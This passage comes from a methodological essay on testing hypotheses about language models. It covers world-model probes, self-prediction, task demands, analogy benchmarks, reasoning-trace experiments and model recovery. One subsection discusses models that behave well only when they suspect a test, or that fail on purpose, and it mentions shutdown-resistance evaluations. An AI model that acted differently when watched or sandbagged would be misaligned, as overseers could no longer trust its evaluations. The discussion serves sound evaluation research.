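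They also fine-tuned the network to predict gravitational force, again with poor results. They then used symbolic regression, an automated search for a formula that fits the data, to describe the network's predictions of the force's strength. Newton's formula is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses and r is the distance between them. The search instead returned a different formula for each of five samples, including one proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)). The method could find the right formula, since it recovered Newton's law all five times for a model given the true variables.

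Vafa and colleagues say that the network behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample. But the procedure they describe uses five random samples of predictions from one fine-tuned network. The changing formulas are good evidence that no simple law describes those predictions, but weaker evidence that the network switches between five laws, because a search for a short formula can give unstable results when none fits well.

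When tested with the same method, networks that almost always chose legal moves in the board game Othello seemed to group together different boards that allowed the same next moves. When researchers fine-tuned one to draw the board, it often got pieces wrong but still produced a board with the right set of legal moves. This supports a rival hypothesis that the networks track enough of the board to find legal moves, but not all of it.

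Other results in the paper suggest that the probe misses some useful knowledge. On Othello, a pretrained transformer scored no better than an untrained one at treating identical boards alike (0.703 and 0.708, where 1 is perfect), and worse at telling different boards apart (0.624 and 0.843). But when both were then trained to predict which color had more pieces, the pretrained network reached 95.6% accuracy and the other 75.4%, so the earlier training had clearly taught it something relevant to the board.

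In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) attributed the orbit result partly to how the network received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own token, so the network had to learn which bins were next to each other, and it learned this only roughly. Liu and colleagues trained new networks on continuous coordinates. A network given 100 past positions very accurately represented the shape of the ellipse, as in Kepler's description of orbits, while one given only two represented the force just as well.

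This adds a hypothesis between Newton's laws and a patchwork of heuristics: the network fits an ellipse and extends it. Liu and colleagues did not overturn the fine-tuning result, because they looked for the variables in the networks' internal activity and did not repeat the fine-tuning test on new quantities. Their evidence for Newtonian mechanics also has a simpler explanation. To predict the next position from only the last two, a network has to calculate something close to acceleration, which is proportional to force. Finding that quantity does not show that the network would use it for anything else.

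### Does a model know itself better than another model does?

Another design keeps the training data the same and changes the learner. Two models train on identical examples of how one of them behaves, then predict that model's behavior in new cases. If both rely only on the examples, they should do about equally well. If the model predicting itself also has *privileged access*, meaning information about itself that an outside observer lacks, it should do better.

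In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) asked models to predict features of their response to a prompt, such as its second character, without first writing the response. Llama 70B and GPT-4o each predicted its own responses better than the other model predicted them. If only one direction had been tested, the winner might simply have been the more capable model. Extra data did not close the gap, as GPT-4o's accuracy in predicting Llama leveled off at about 35%.

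The advantage disappeared when the question was whether Llama would change its answer in response to a hint or a challenge such as "Are you sure?" *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2025) nevertheless reported privileged access on three tasks, including predicting the effect of removing a hint. In another task, models described what kinds of input activated particular internal features of Llama-3.1-8B.

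In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) ran a broader test with CHIVE, a system that finds unexpected behavior in a model's responses, edits the prompt and measures whether the behavior changes. They trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 23,944 examples, with each model learning about either itself or the other model, then tested them on more than 1,300 new edits for each target. The model trained on itself had no advantage over the other model for either target.

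| Study | What the models predicted | Target model itself | Other model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binder and colleagues | Properties of Llama 70B's responses | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |
| Binder and colleagues | Properties of GPT-4o's responses | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama 70B) |
| Binder and colleagues | Whether Llama 70B would change its answer | 74.5% | 76.5% (GPT-4o) |
| Li and colleagues | Descriptions of Llama-3.1-8B's features (score out of 100) | 76.2 | 77.0 (Llama-3-8B), 70.3 (Qwen3-8B) |
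| Karvonen and colleagues | Whether editing the prompt would change behavior | No advantage | Matched the target model |

Summaries of this research can seem to contradict each other because they refer to different tasks. Binder and colleagues found an advantage for short responses but none for hints. Karvonen and colleagues list that study as finding no privileged access, but they cite only the hint result. The groups do disagree about hints and prompt edits, where Li and colleagues found an advantage and the other two groups did not. Karvonen and colleagues used the same pair of models as Li and colleagues, so the choice of models probably doesn't explain the disagreement. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the effect may be fragile, or that it may need more training data to appear when the task is more varied.

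Llama-3-8B, a close relative of the target, described the target's features as well as the target did. "Privileged" access should not extend to a relative, so similarity between the models explains this result better. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) makes a related objection, that a model may predict itself better than another model does because of other differences between the two. Future tests should include a close relative that behaves differently from the target. If it predicts the target equally well, similarity is enough to explain the advantage.

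Binder and colleagues suggest that a model may simulate its response internally and then identify the property it was asked about. This would explain why the models could predict features of short responses but not the main character of a story they had yet to write. It would also explain why GPT-4o, after further training changed its behavior, predicted its new behavior more accurately (35.4%) than its old behavior (21.7%), although none of the new examples asked it to describe itself.

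Evidence from other designs is also mixed. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that models' explanations of their own behavior helped others predict that behavior more than explanations from different model families did. But the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes an experiment in which models were no better at judging the randomness setting used to generate their own text than the one used for other models' text.

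### From small networks to large ones

Most of these experiments used small networks because researchers could control all the data the networks were trained on. Their numerical results do not carry over directly to other networks. In the regression experiments, a smaller transformer switched from memorizing to generalizing between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks, well below the threshold for the main network. Park and colleagues found that a network four times as wide needed 16 times as many tables before it relied on pair counts from the prompt alone. A larger network has more room to store its training tasks, so size can favor memorization, though widening the main regression network did not change its threshold.

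For language models, it is unclear what number to compare with the threshold. Raventós and colleagues acknowledge that a collection of web text has no agreed list of tasks, and they leave open how far their findings apply to language.

Chan and colleagues found that their small transformers generalized from examples in the prompt mainly by similarity, but language models trained on ordinary text relied more on rules, and larger ones did so more strongly. The researchers suggested that the structure of language was responsible. In support of this, they showed that training small transformers on data with a similar rule-like structure also made them rely more on rules.

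A language model trained on millions of English questions already has evidence about which auxiliary to move, even if the fine-tuning examples fit both rules. The test still measures how the model generalizes, but it doesn't show what the network would have learned from the ambiguous examples alone. *How to Plant Trees in Language Models* (2023) studies how pretraining and the network's design affect which rule the model adopts.

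Failure is harder to interpret in large models too. Vafa and colleagues gave o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro a planet's path and the strength of the force at 10 of 450 points, and asked for the missing values. The prompt did not say that the values were forces. Most predictions were poor, although models like these can state Newton's law when asked. The result shows that the models did not apply the law to unlabeled numbers, but they may still have learned it.

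A researcher can adapt the design to a large model by using invented words or symbols and testing the model before fine-tuning it. If the model already favors one rule, the ambiguous examples did not create that preference. The researcher can then fine-tune several copies on the examples in different orders to see whether they all favor the same rule, since a single copy may favor one by chance.

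## Ruling out other reasons for a pass or a failure

A model can fail a test of an ability it has, and it can pass without having the ability. Developmental psychologists often face the first problem. A child may understand what another person believes but fail a question about it because the wording is confusing or there is too much to remember. Psychologists call these extra requirements *task demands*. *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models* (Hu and Frank, 2024) applied the idea to neural networks.

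Task demands differ from difficulty. In an arithmetic test, larger numbers make the arithmetic itself harder. Putting the same sum into a story adds a task demand, because the model also has to work out which operation the story describes.

Hu and Frank tested models on the same questions in more and less demanding ways. In one question, the total price of a coat and a chair is $13, the chair is $10 more expensive, and the task is to find the price of the coat. The correct answer is $1.50, but $3 is tempting. The model has to write the answer in the more demanding version, while in the other the researchers check whether it gives $1.50 a higher probability than $3. Across four kinds of task, models did worse with the more demanding method, and the gap was largest for models with fewer parameters or less training. A demanding test can therefore exaggerate the difference in ability between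 small and large models.

Psychologists distinguish *competence*, what a system can do, from *performance*, what it does on a particular occasion. The cognitive scientist Chaz Firestone applied this distinction to comparisons between people and machines in 2020. Given this distinction, a failure is evidence against an ability only if the model can meet the test's other demands, and a pass is evidence for the ability only if the model could not easily have passed without it.

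To check whether a model failed because it lacks the ability, researchers can give it a task that has the same side demands but does not need the ability, such as the comprehension checks Wu and colleagues used for unfamiliar rules. If a model passes, they can test it again on a version of the task in which the suspected shortcut no longer works. Lin (2026) describes an example in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*. In tests of whether models can track a character's false belief, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 97.5% to 0% when the story put an object on a box instead of in it.

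### Analogies in a scrambled alphabet

In *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022), Webb, Holyoak and Lu compared GPT-3 with 57 students on problems such as "If *a b c d* becomes *a b c e*, what does *i j k l* become?" Most people answer *i j k m*. GPT-3 beat the students' average on most types of problem, and the researchers concluded that it had acquired an ability to reason by analogy.

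Hodel and West (2023), in *Response*, objected that similar problems appear on websites, so GPT-3 might have learned from them. They gave GPT-3 a scrambled alphabet beginning *x y l k w b f z t n* and made letters move two places instead of one. GPT-3 scored below 10% on four of the six types of problem, while 121 students still did well. GPT-3 did well on the other two types, deleting a repeated letter and sorting letters, where the answers use only letters already in the problem.

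Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested three GPT models on alphabets with 2 to 20 letters out of place, and on sequences of symbols. On the simplest problems, people were about as accurate as with the normal alphabet, but the models did much worse, especially with symbols. The models seemed to understand the new alphabets, since GPT-4, when asked directly, named the next letter every time and the previous letter at least 97% of the time.

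Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2025), in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, replied that the models had trouble counting, not reasoning by analogy. They asked GPT-4 how far apart two letters were in the scrambled alphabet. The letters were never more than two places apart, but GPT-4 was right only 10.8% of the time. They then let GPT-4 write and run code.

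In one problem, *q a h v* changes to *q a h m*, and GPT-4 has to change *k w b f* in the same way. GPT-4 used code to find that *q a h v* occupies positions 12 to 15 in the scrambled alphabet, counting from zero, and that the last letter moves to position 17. Moving *f* forward two places gives *t*, so the answer is *k w b t*. With code, GPT-4 did about as well as people. When the researchers told the same version not to run code, it got 22.5% right, compared with 21.7% for ordinary GPT-4. This shows that running the code caused the improvement, not some other difference between the versions.

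Lewis and Mitchell objected that nobody needs to know a letter's position to solve these problems, only what "next" means in the new alphabet. They added that the code turns an unfamiliar sequence of letters into familiar numbers. The code therefore both did the counting and made the problem more familiar, and either change could explain an improvement. Webb and colleagues answered that people also solve problems by recasting them in familiar terms, and that GPT-4 produced the conversion on its own. Their reply is a fair point about what counts as reasoning, but it does not separate the two explanations. A tool that reported only the distance between two letters would have done the counting without turning the whole problem into numbers.

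The two checks on GPT-4 tested different skills, which is why their results seem to conflict. Naming the next letter requires applying a relation that the question supplies. Solving an analogy also requires finding the relation, which is closer to judging how far apart two letters are. A comprehension check should therefore cover every operation the solution needs. The researchers still disagree about whether finding the distance is a side demand or part of the analogy, which is a matter of definition that no experiment can settle.

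Trouble with counting does not explain all of Lewis and Mitchell's results. They also used grids of digits with one empty cell. When they moved the empty cell from the bottom right to a random position, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 81% to 48%, while people's went from 72% to 77%. GPT-4 could identify the empty cell in all nine positions. But these grids may impose a different side demand, because filling a gap in the middle is less like a language model's usual task of continuing a text. Replacing the digits with symbols barely affected GPT-4, which suggests it did not depend on familiar digits.

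De Varda, Saponaro and Marelli (2025), in *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, repeated the original experiments with another model, Mixtral-8x7B, and confirmed the main effects for the digit grids. The result is therefore less likely to be peculiar to GPT-3, but repeating the same problems cannot rule out a shortcut that all the problems share.

Some answers marked wrong were also defensible. Suppose *x k l y w* becomes *x y l k w*. The intended rule is to sort the letters by the scrambled alphabet, but swapping the second and fourth letters gives the same result. For *h r q a j*, though, sorting gives *j r q a h* and swapping gives *h a q r j*. In the 2024 preprint of Webb and colleagues' reply, 46% of the errors GPT-4 made when using code followed a valid alternative rule. A similar share of people's errors, 39%, did so in Lewis and Mitchell's data.

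*Alphabet-Sequence Analogical Reasoning Across Large Language Models* (Long, Xu and Parhi, 2026) tested newer models on the scrambled alphabet. In the earlier work, people averaged 51.5% on the two-place problems.

| Model | Letters one place apart | Letters two places apart |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning effort | 99.2% | 97.3% |
| Kimi-K3 | 90.5% | 85.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 80.7% | 76.0% |
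| Qwen3.8-27B | 64.3% | 62.7% |
| GLM-5.3 | 58.7% | 29.5% |

Scrambling the alphabet does not make language models in general fail. The amount of computation also matters, since GPT-5.4 scored 89.3% on the one-place problems at low effort. But Long and colleagues used a single alphabet from a benchmark whose problems first appeared online in 2023, so the models may have seen it. Webb and colleagues had addressed this concern in their preprint. They tested GPT-4 on a newly scrambled alphabet and got nearly the same results.

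The low scores need checking as well. Long and colleagues accepted only the intended answer, and Qwen3.8-27B got 3% on two-place problems that asked it to repair a faulty sequence. In the 2024 preprint, GPT-4 with code got all ten problems of this type wrong, but each answer followed a valid alternative rule. Some of Qwen's wrong answers could also follow valid alternative rules.

### The Illusion of Thinking

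In *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Shojaee and colleagues at Apple tested reasoning models, which write out long reasoning before they answer, on puzzles that could be made gradually larger. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the solver moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. Reasoning models did no better than ordinary models on small puzzles but clearly better on medium ones. On large puzzles, the accuracy of both kinds of model fell to zero, which the researchers took as evidence of a fundamental limitation.

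*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), by Alex Lawsen, raised two objections. First, the solutions to large puzzles were too long for the models to write out. Models could write a program to solve the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks, so their failure to list every move may not have been a failure of reasoning. Second, some of the other puzzles had no solution. In River Crossing, pairs of people have to cross a river in a small boat under rules about who may be left with whom. This is impossible with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three, so a score of zero there is no evidence of the model's ability.

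The shortest solution for n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves. To show how far the first objection goes, the table gives the chance of completing all of them without a mistake, assuming that each move takes ten tokens and has the same small risk of error.

| Disks | Moves | Tokens | No mistakes, at 99% accuracy per move | No mistakes, at 99.9% accuracy per move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 310 | 73% | 97% |
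| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 8% | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 0.003% | 36% |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 | about 0% | about 0% |

The Apple researchers allowed about 64,000 tokens. On these assumptions, that is plenty for eight disks but too few for 13 or more. Output limits can explain failures on the largest puzzles, but not those near eight disks, where performance began to fall sharply. A small, constant error rate could produce much of that decline without a sudden loss of ability.

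These explanations predict different kinds of failure, so a researcher can learn more from where a solution first goes wrong than from the final score. A model that runs out of space should make legal moves until its output stops. In an example from *BeyondBench* (2025), a small model, Qwen3-4B, made an illegal move at step 23 of a seven-disk puzzle. At step 63 it wrote that the puzzle was solved, although the solution takes 127 moves. If the error rate is constant, first mistakes should come at about the same step whatever the number of disks. If they come earlier in larger puzzles, something else is also going wrong.

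Writing a program that solves the 15-disk Tower of Hanoi is weak evidence of reasoning, because the puzzle is a standard programming exercise and a model could recall the solution. The Apple researchers also found that giving models the algorithm did not prevent the collapse in accuracy. These results suggest that the models knew the method but could not carry it out reliably over many steps. Whether this counts as a failure of reasoning depends on whether reasoning includes accurate execution.

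*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) repeated two of the experiments. Models still struggled with about eight disks when they could solve the Tower of Hanoi in stages, so the length of a single answer was not the only obstacle. They solved River Crossing puzzles with more than 100 pairs when a solution existed. These puzzles are easier than they sound because large ones need a boat for at least four people, which lets the solver repeat one routine in which two pairs cross and one pair returns. Neither answer length nor unsolvable puzzles explain a failure the Apple researchers reported with only three pairs, a puzzle that can be solved in 11 moves.

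### Is it the text, the hidden states or the extra computation?

Models often do better when they write out their reasoning, but doing so both lets them reread earlier steps and adds computation before the answer. *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought*, a position paper from April 2026, compares three explanations of the benefit. The written text may carry the reasoning, the network's internal activity (its *hidden states*) may carry it, or the extra computation may help regardless of its form.

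Suppose a model is working out 17 × 24 + 9. It writes that 17 × 24 is 408 and then answers 417. A researcher could change one thing at a time:

| Change | If the text carries the result | If hidden states carry it | If only extra computation matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change the written 408 to 418 | 427 | 417 | 417 |
| Replace the written steps with the same number of dots | A guess | No firm prediction | 417 |
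| Keep the text, but copy in hidden states from a run in which the product was 418 | 417 | 427 | 417 |

The position paper sets three requirements for such a test:

1. **Change one factor.** Rewriting a step should not also make the reasoning longer, for example.
2. **Match the computation.** Each change needs a control that uses the same amount. The control for changing a meaningful step is other text of the same length, and the control for changing hidden states is a sham change that should not affect the result. A further condition adds computation alone.
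3. **Fix the verdict in advance,** as in any critical test.

The best evidence for extra computation comes from *filler tokens*. In a 2024 experiment, Jacob Pfau, William Merrill and Samuel Bowman trained small networks to solve two kinds of problem with a row of meaningless dots in place of written reasoning. The networks could not solve these problems without the dots, so the extra positions themselves must have helped. This shows that written content is sometimes unnecessary. But the networks needed special training to use the dots, so the experiment does not show that language models ordinarily ignore written content.

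The position paper reports its own comparison on three language models. For each explanation, it tests several methods of improving the model's answers and selects the best one. It then compares the selected methods using the same amount of compute.

| Task | Most effective change | Lead over the next best |
|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | Hidden states | 1.9 points |
| Questions requiring a written search plan | Written text | 2.3 points |
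| Competition mathematics | Extra computation | 3.4 points |
| Programming | No clear winner | 0.6 points |

On school mathematics, disabling the relevant hidden states lowered accuracy by 8.6 points more than a sham change did. Models also did better when the researcher kept those states and corrupted the text than when the researcher kept the text and corrupted the states. The reverse was true on the questions that required a written plan.

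The paper concludes that hidden states should be the default object of study, as a working assumption rather than a verdict for every task. Even that may be too strong. The leads are small, and a family of methods could win because researchers have developed it further rather than because it matches how the model normally reasons. The task itself required the written plan, which favored the text from the start. Matching the resources each method uses is also difficult, because it requires deciding how many generated tokens are equivalent to one tool call or one change to the hidden states.

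Nwadike and colleagues instead recommend that researchers default to judging reasoning mainly by its written steps. Before relying on those steps as evidence, a researcher can check whether changing a necessary step changes the answer.

### When a model suspects a test

People often behave differently when they know someone is watching, and a model may do the same. This is a problem for alignment evaluations, which test whether a model behaves as its developers intend. A model that passes may behave well everywhere, or only when it suspects it is being tested.

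Suppose a model always behaves well when it suspects a test but misbehaves 10% of the time when it doesn't. If it suspects a test in 96% of cases, it will behave well in 99.6% of them. 100 good results in a row would favor the hypothesis that the model always behaves well over this one by only about 1.5 to 1. Nearly all of the useful evidence comes from the four or so cases in which the model did not suspect a test.

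Looking only at cases where the model doesn't mention that it may be in a test does not fully solve the problem. These cases are few and may differ from the rest in other ways, and a model may suspect a test without writing so. A model that does mention the possibility might have behaved the same way without the suspicion, so frequent mentions do not show that suspicion changed the model's behavior.

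A better control changes the clues that make a scenario look artificial but keeps the decision the same. If behavior changes with the clues, the original result does not show how the model would behave in ordinary use. If behavior stays the same, the researcher still has to check that the clues affected the model's suspicion. Records of real use provide another comparison, but they rarely contain the unusual situations that researchers build tests to create.

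If a model suspects it is being tested, that is less of a problem when it passes a test of ability, because it can't solve a hard problem just by suspecting a test. But it could fail on purpose, so suspicion could still explain a failure. The problem is most serious for tests of motives, such as the experiments on whether models resist shutdown.

### Choosing controls

Small details of a prompt can also produce a pass or a failure. *From Prompts to Constructs* (Lin, 2027) describes a study of moral dilemmas in which relabeling "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)" reversed many of the models' preferences. It also reviews other work in which format changes moved accuracy by as much as 76 percentage points.

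The order of the answers can affect a model's score, so a test that always puts the correct answer first can overstate the model's ability. Lewis and Mitchell asked GPT-4 which of two stories was more analogous to a third. GPT-4 got all 18 problems right when the correct story came first, but 13 when it came second. People got 78% right in both orders.

The stories also allowed a shortcut, because the correct story often resembled the original story sentence by sentence. When Lewis and Mitchell paraphrased the correct story, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 86% to 72%, and people's fell from 78% to 70%. With only 18 stories, they could not tell whether GPT-4 relied on the resemblance more than people did.

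Testing one detail at a time can miss combinations that matter. *Prompt architecture induces methodological artifacts in large language models* describes an experiment that varied five features of a prompt, including whether the labels were letters or symbols. Each feature had two versions, which gave 2⁵ = 32 prompts per question. Testing all 32 lets a researcher measure each feature's effect and see whether it depends on the others.

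No set of controls can exclude every alternative, but a researcher can still draw limited conclusions. If a model passes new problems on which the known shortcuts fail, it has the ability under at least those conditions, even if it fails other versions. A failure shows only that the model did not succeed with that prompt and amount of computation. It is stronger evidence that the model lacks the ability if the model keeps failing as the researcher removes, one by one, the demands unrelated to the ability.

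| Threat | Possible effect | Control |
|---|---|---|
| The model misreads the instructions | False failure | Ask simpler questions about every operation the solution needs |
| The task needs another skill, such as counting | False failure | Supply that skill alone, and check that nothing else changed |
| The answer is too long, or the model has too little computation | False failure | Calculate the length needed, raise the limit and find the first error |
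| The problem has no solution | False failure | Solve every problem independently before the test |
| Another answer is also valid | False failure | Accept every valid answer, or rewrite the problem so that only one rule fits |
| The model has seen the problems | False pass | Write new problems, including a new alphabet or set of rules |
| The correct answer resembles the question | False pass | Paraphrase it, or make a wrong answer resemble the question more |
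| The model prefers an answer in a certain position | Either | Show every order and report each result separately |
| The wording, labels or format affect the answer | Either | Test several equivalent versions, in combination |
| A change to the written reasoning also changes the amount of computation | Either | Add a condition with the same computation but no useful text |
| The model suspects a test | Either | Vary the clues that suggest a test, and compare with ordinary use |

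## Simulating the hypotheses before running the test

A test with good controls can still fail if the researcher is wrong about what the hypotheses predict. Intuition about these predictions is unreliable because a hypothesis about a procedure usually leaves out details that determine the result of a particular experiment, such as how long a step takes or how often it goes wrong. The remedy is to write each hypothesis as a program and run it on the planned questions. A long dispute about human memory shows how badly intuition can mislead.

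### One straight line, two explanations

In 1966, the psychologist Saul Sternberg had people memorize a short list of digits. He then showed them a digit and timed how long they took to decide whether it was on the list. Each extra item added about 40 milliseconds. This suggests a *serial* search, which compares the digit with one remembered item at a time. If each comparison takes 40 ms and everything else takes 400 ms, the average time for a list of n items is:

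serial time = 400 + 40n

In a *parallel* search, all the comparisons start at once. It may seem that such a search would take equally long for any list, but when the digit is not on the list, a person has to wait for the slowest comparison, and the slowest of six usually takes longer than the slowest of two. If comparison times vary randomly around an average of m (and follow an exponential distribution), the average total is:

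parallel time = 400 + m × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n)

With m fixed at 40 ms, the time rises by less with each added item. Sternberg showed that no parallel search of this kind could keep up with the straight line he had found. That ruled out parallel search with *unlimited capacity*, in which a comparison takes equally long however many others are running. But the comparisons might slow one another down. Suppose m grows with the length of the list:

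m = 40n / (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n)

The sum then cancels out of the parallel formula and leaves 400 + 40n, the same line as for serial search.

| Items on the list | Serial | Parallel, unlimited capacity | Parallel, limited capacity | Average comparison (m) with limited capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 440 ms | 440 ms | 440 ms | 40 ms |
| 2 | 480 ms | 460 ms | 480 ms | 53 ms |
| 4 | 560 ms | 483 ms | 560 ms | 77 ms |
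| 6 | 640 ms | 498 ms | 640 ms | 98 ms |

*Mimicry* is the ability of one hypothesis to produce the data that another predicts. Townsend (1990), in *Serial vs. Parallel Processing*, recounts how he and others discovered mimicry between serial and parallel models around 1970, and how later theorems proved that wide classes of these models are equivalent. When response time rises in a straight line with the length of the list being searched, the result mainly shows that capacity is limited. A flat line is more informative, because a serial search could produce one only by speeding up in proportion to the length of the list.

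Twenty years later, Townsend found that many researchers still treated a straight line as proof of serial search, sometimes because they considered that explanation simpler. He replied that simplicity is hard to measure, and that researchers should test separately whether the search is serial if that matters to their conclusion.

*Factorial designs* provide such a test. The list always has two items, and the experimenter slows either comparison, both or neither, for example by choosing a remembered word that sounds like the test word. The experimenter then calculates:

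interaction = (time with both slow − time with only the first slow) − (time with only the second slow − time with neither slow)

In a serial search the two times add up, so slowing the second comparison costs the same whether or not the first is slow. In a parallel search, a person waits only for the slower comparison, so once one is slow, slowing the other costs little. Suppose a comparison always takes 40 ms when fast and 80 ms when slow:

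| Search | Neither slow | One slow | Both slow | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serial | 80 ms | 120 ms | 160 ms | 0 |
| Parallel | 40 ms | 80 ms | 80 ms | −40 ms |

The list length is fixed, so a slowdown on longer lists can't confound the result. The design assumes that slowing one comparison doesn't change how long the other takes. A parallel search would break this assumption if the capacity freed by a finished comparison went to the one still running. The total time would then depend on the total work, the interaction would be zero, and the search would look serial.

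In an experiment published in 2004, five people in Belgrade did this task with pairs of nonsense words. One person's times fitted serial search throughout, and another's fitted parallel search. The other three seemed to search serially when the test word came soon after the list and in parallel when it came later. Averaging the five people's times would have produced no interaction, suggesting that everyone searched serially. The evidence for serial search was weaker than the evidence for parallel search because it came partly from failing to find an interaction.

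Simulation has changed conclusions about visual search too. Thornton and Gilden (2007) simulated serial and parallel accounts of a task in which a display can contain several targets. They found that limited-capacity parallel search better explained many tasks that psychologists had presumed to be serial.

### Why a good fit can mean little

The limited-capacity model matched Sternberg's line because m could take any value for each list length. With other values, it would also have matched times that curved upward or downward. *How persuasive is a good fit?* (Roberts and Pashler, 2000) argues more generally that, to judge a close fit, a reader also needs to know which results the theory could not have fitted, how firmly the data rule out those results, and how likely those results were beforehand.

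Critics answered with examples of lasting theories, including Kepler's, that first gained support from good fits. In *Reply to Rodgers and Rowe (2002)*, Roberts and Pashler replied that Kepler's theory clearly ruled out some possible observations, so the data might have contradicted it. They objected only to fits that a theory could hardly have failed to achieve.

A flexible hypothesis about a neural network can have the same problem. "The model recalls some answers and works out the rest" fits any rate of old answers from 0 to 100%. This hypothesis becomes testable if the researcher predicts the rate beforehand, perhaps from how well the model can complete each original problem. *Do Language Models Align with Brains?* (2026) raises a similar concern about studies that use a language model's internal activity to predict brain recordings. That activity contains so many variables that a flexible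 statistical method may predict the recordings well even if the model is not organized like the brain's language system.

A hypothesis can fit behavior better than its rival even though it could not have produced that behavior. In *The Importance of Falsification in Computational Cognitive Modeling* (2017), Palminteri, Wyart and Koechlin simulated a learner choosing between two symbols. One symbol paid off 80% of the time and the other 20%, and the odds swapped after 15 trials. They compared two explanations of the learner's choices: a rule that tends to repeat the previous choice and ignores rewards, and a rule that tends to repeat a choice after a reward and switch after a failure. The repetition rule predicted the next choice better when the researchers gave both rules the learner's actual previous choice on every trial. But when each rule had to generate its own choices from the start,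 the repetition rule could not follow the swap.

In a survey of about 300 recent papers, Palminteri and colleagues found that as many as 82% of those using computational models did not simulate them.

### Model recovery step by step

*Model recovery* checks whether the analysis can identify the hypothesis that produced a set of simulated answers. Palminteri and colleagues recommend doing this before collecting any real data, as do Wilson and Collins (2019), in *Ten simple rules for the computational modeling of behavioral data*. For a test of a language model, the steps are:

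1. Write each hypothesis as a program that reads the planned questions and produces answers, including mistakes.
2. Choose a plausible range for every unknown quantity, such as how often recall fails.
3. Run each program through the whole experiment many times, with the planned number of questions and new values from those ranges each time.
4. Analyze every simulated data set exactly as planned for the real one.
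5. Count how often the analysis chooses each hypothesis. The resulting table is a *confusion matrix*.
6. If the analysis often confuses two hypotheses, change the questions or the analysis and repeat the process.

The following confusion matrix uses invented numbers. Each program has gone through a test of 20 altered arithmetic problems 100 times.

| Program that produced the answers | Analysis chose recall | Analysis chose narrow heuristics | Analysis chose general procedure |
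|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 96 | 4 | 0 |
| Narrow heuristics | 3 | 55 | 42 |
| General procedure | 0 | 8 | 92 |

The analysis recognizes a general procedure 92% of the time. That does not make it 92% reliable when it reports one, because it also reports one in 42 of the runs that came from heuristics. If all three hypotheses are equally likely beforehand, the probability that such a report is correct is:

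92 / (0 + 42 + 92) = 69%

A report of recall is correct 97% of the time. This design can therefore detect recall, but it needs more problems on which heuristics and a general procedure would make different mistakes.

Wilson and Collins found a larger gap of this kind when they simulated five strategies for choosing between two slot machines. Their analysis always recognized random choices, but only 54% of its reports of random choices were correct, because noisy versions of other strategies looked random. It recognized the most complex strategy in just 30% of cases, but 97% of its reports of that strategy were correct. When they made the strategies less noisy, the 30% rose to 72%. A confusion matrix therefore depends on the assumptions behind the simulated behavior, and the researcher should repeat the simulation if the real answers are noisier than expected.

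After the experiment, the researcher should simulate the winning hypothesis again, using the parameter values estimated from the real data, to check that it reproduces the pattern that prompted the study. Wilson and Collins point out that even if it does, it is only the best of the hypotheses compared. Palminteri and colleagues recommend including at least one hypothesis that can produce the pattern and one that can't.

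### Networks with known mechanisms

Some hypotheses are hard to write as programs. A program that returns a stored answer is easy to write, but simulating "the model works out the answer to any word problem" would require a program that can solve any word problem. A researcher can instead train two networks, one to behave as each hypothesis describes, and give both the test.

Both can start as copies of the same small model. The researcher trains the memorizer on 200 original problems until it reproduces their answers. Replacing those answers with arbitrary numbers makes sure that it can't calculate them, as in the binary arithmetic control with unrelated outputs. The generalizer trains on thousands of new problems with similar wording, and never sees the same problem twice. The results might look like this (the numbers are invented):

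| Network | Gives the trained or correct answer to the originals | Gives the old answer to altered problems | Gives the correct answer to altered problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorizer | 98% | 70% | 3% |
| Generalizer | 96% | 4% | 88% |

Only the altered problems distinguish the two networks. If both networks had given the old answer equally often, the researcher would know before testing the real model that the old-answer rate was useless as a measure.

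The comparison also helps interpret the rate of the model under study. The memorizer gives the old answer to only 70% of the altered problems, because some edits prevent it from recalling the answer. If the model under study gives the old answer to 37% of them, its rate is halfway between those of the two networks, and it may be recalling about half of the answers.

This calibration is uncertain because a large model that saw a problem a few times among trillions of words may store it differently from a small one that practiced it hundreds of times. The generalizer may also have learned a collection of heuristics, so the researcher should test it on longer problems and unusual numbers before treating it as an example of a general procedure. The regression experiments avoided these problems because Raventós and colleagues could calculate exactly what a perfect memorizer and a perfect generalizer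 would predict.

### Choosing the most telling inputs

Once the hypotheses are programs, a computer can search for the questions that best separate them. The usual measure is *expected information gain*, the average amount by which an answer will reduce uncertainty about which hypothesis is true:

expected information from question x = U(now) − Σ P(y given x) × U(after answer y)

U is the uncertainty in bits, −Σ p log₂ p, where each p is the probability of one hypothesis. With two equally likely hypotheses, U is 1 bit. *Designing Optimal Behavioral Experiments Using Machine Learning* (2023) uses this measure to tell models apart and to estimate their parameters.

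*Practical optimal experiment design with probabilistic programs* (Ouyang, Tessler and colleagues, 2016) gives an example in which people see four coin tosses and predict the next one. One hypothesis is that they assume the coin is fair. The other is that they think it may be biased, consider every degree of bias equally likely at first, and learn from the tosses.

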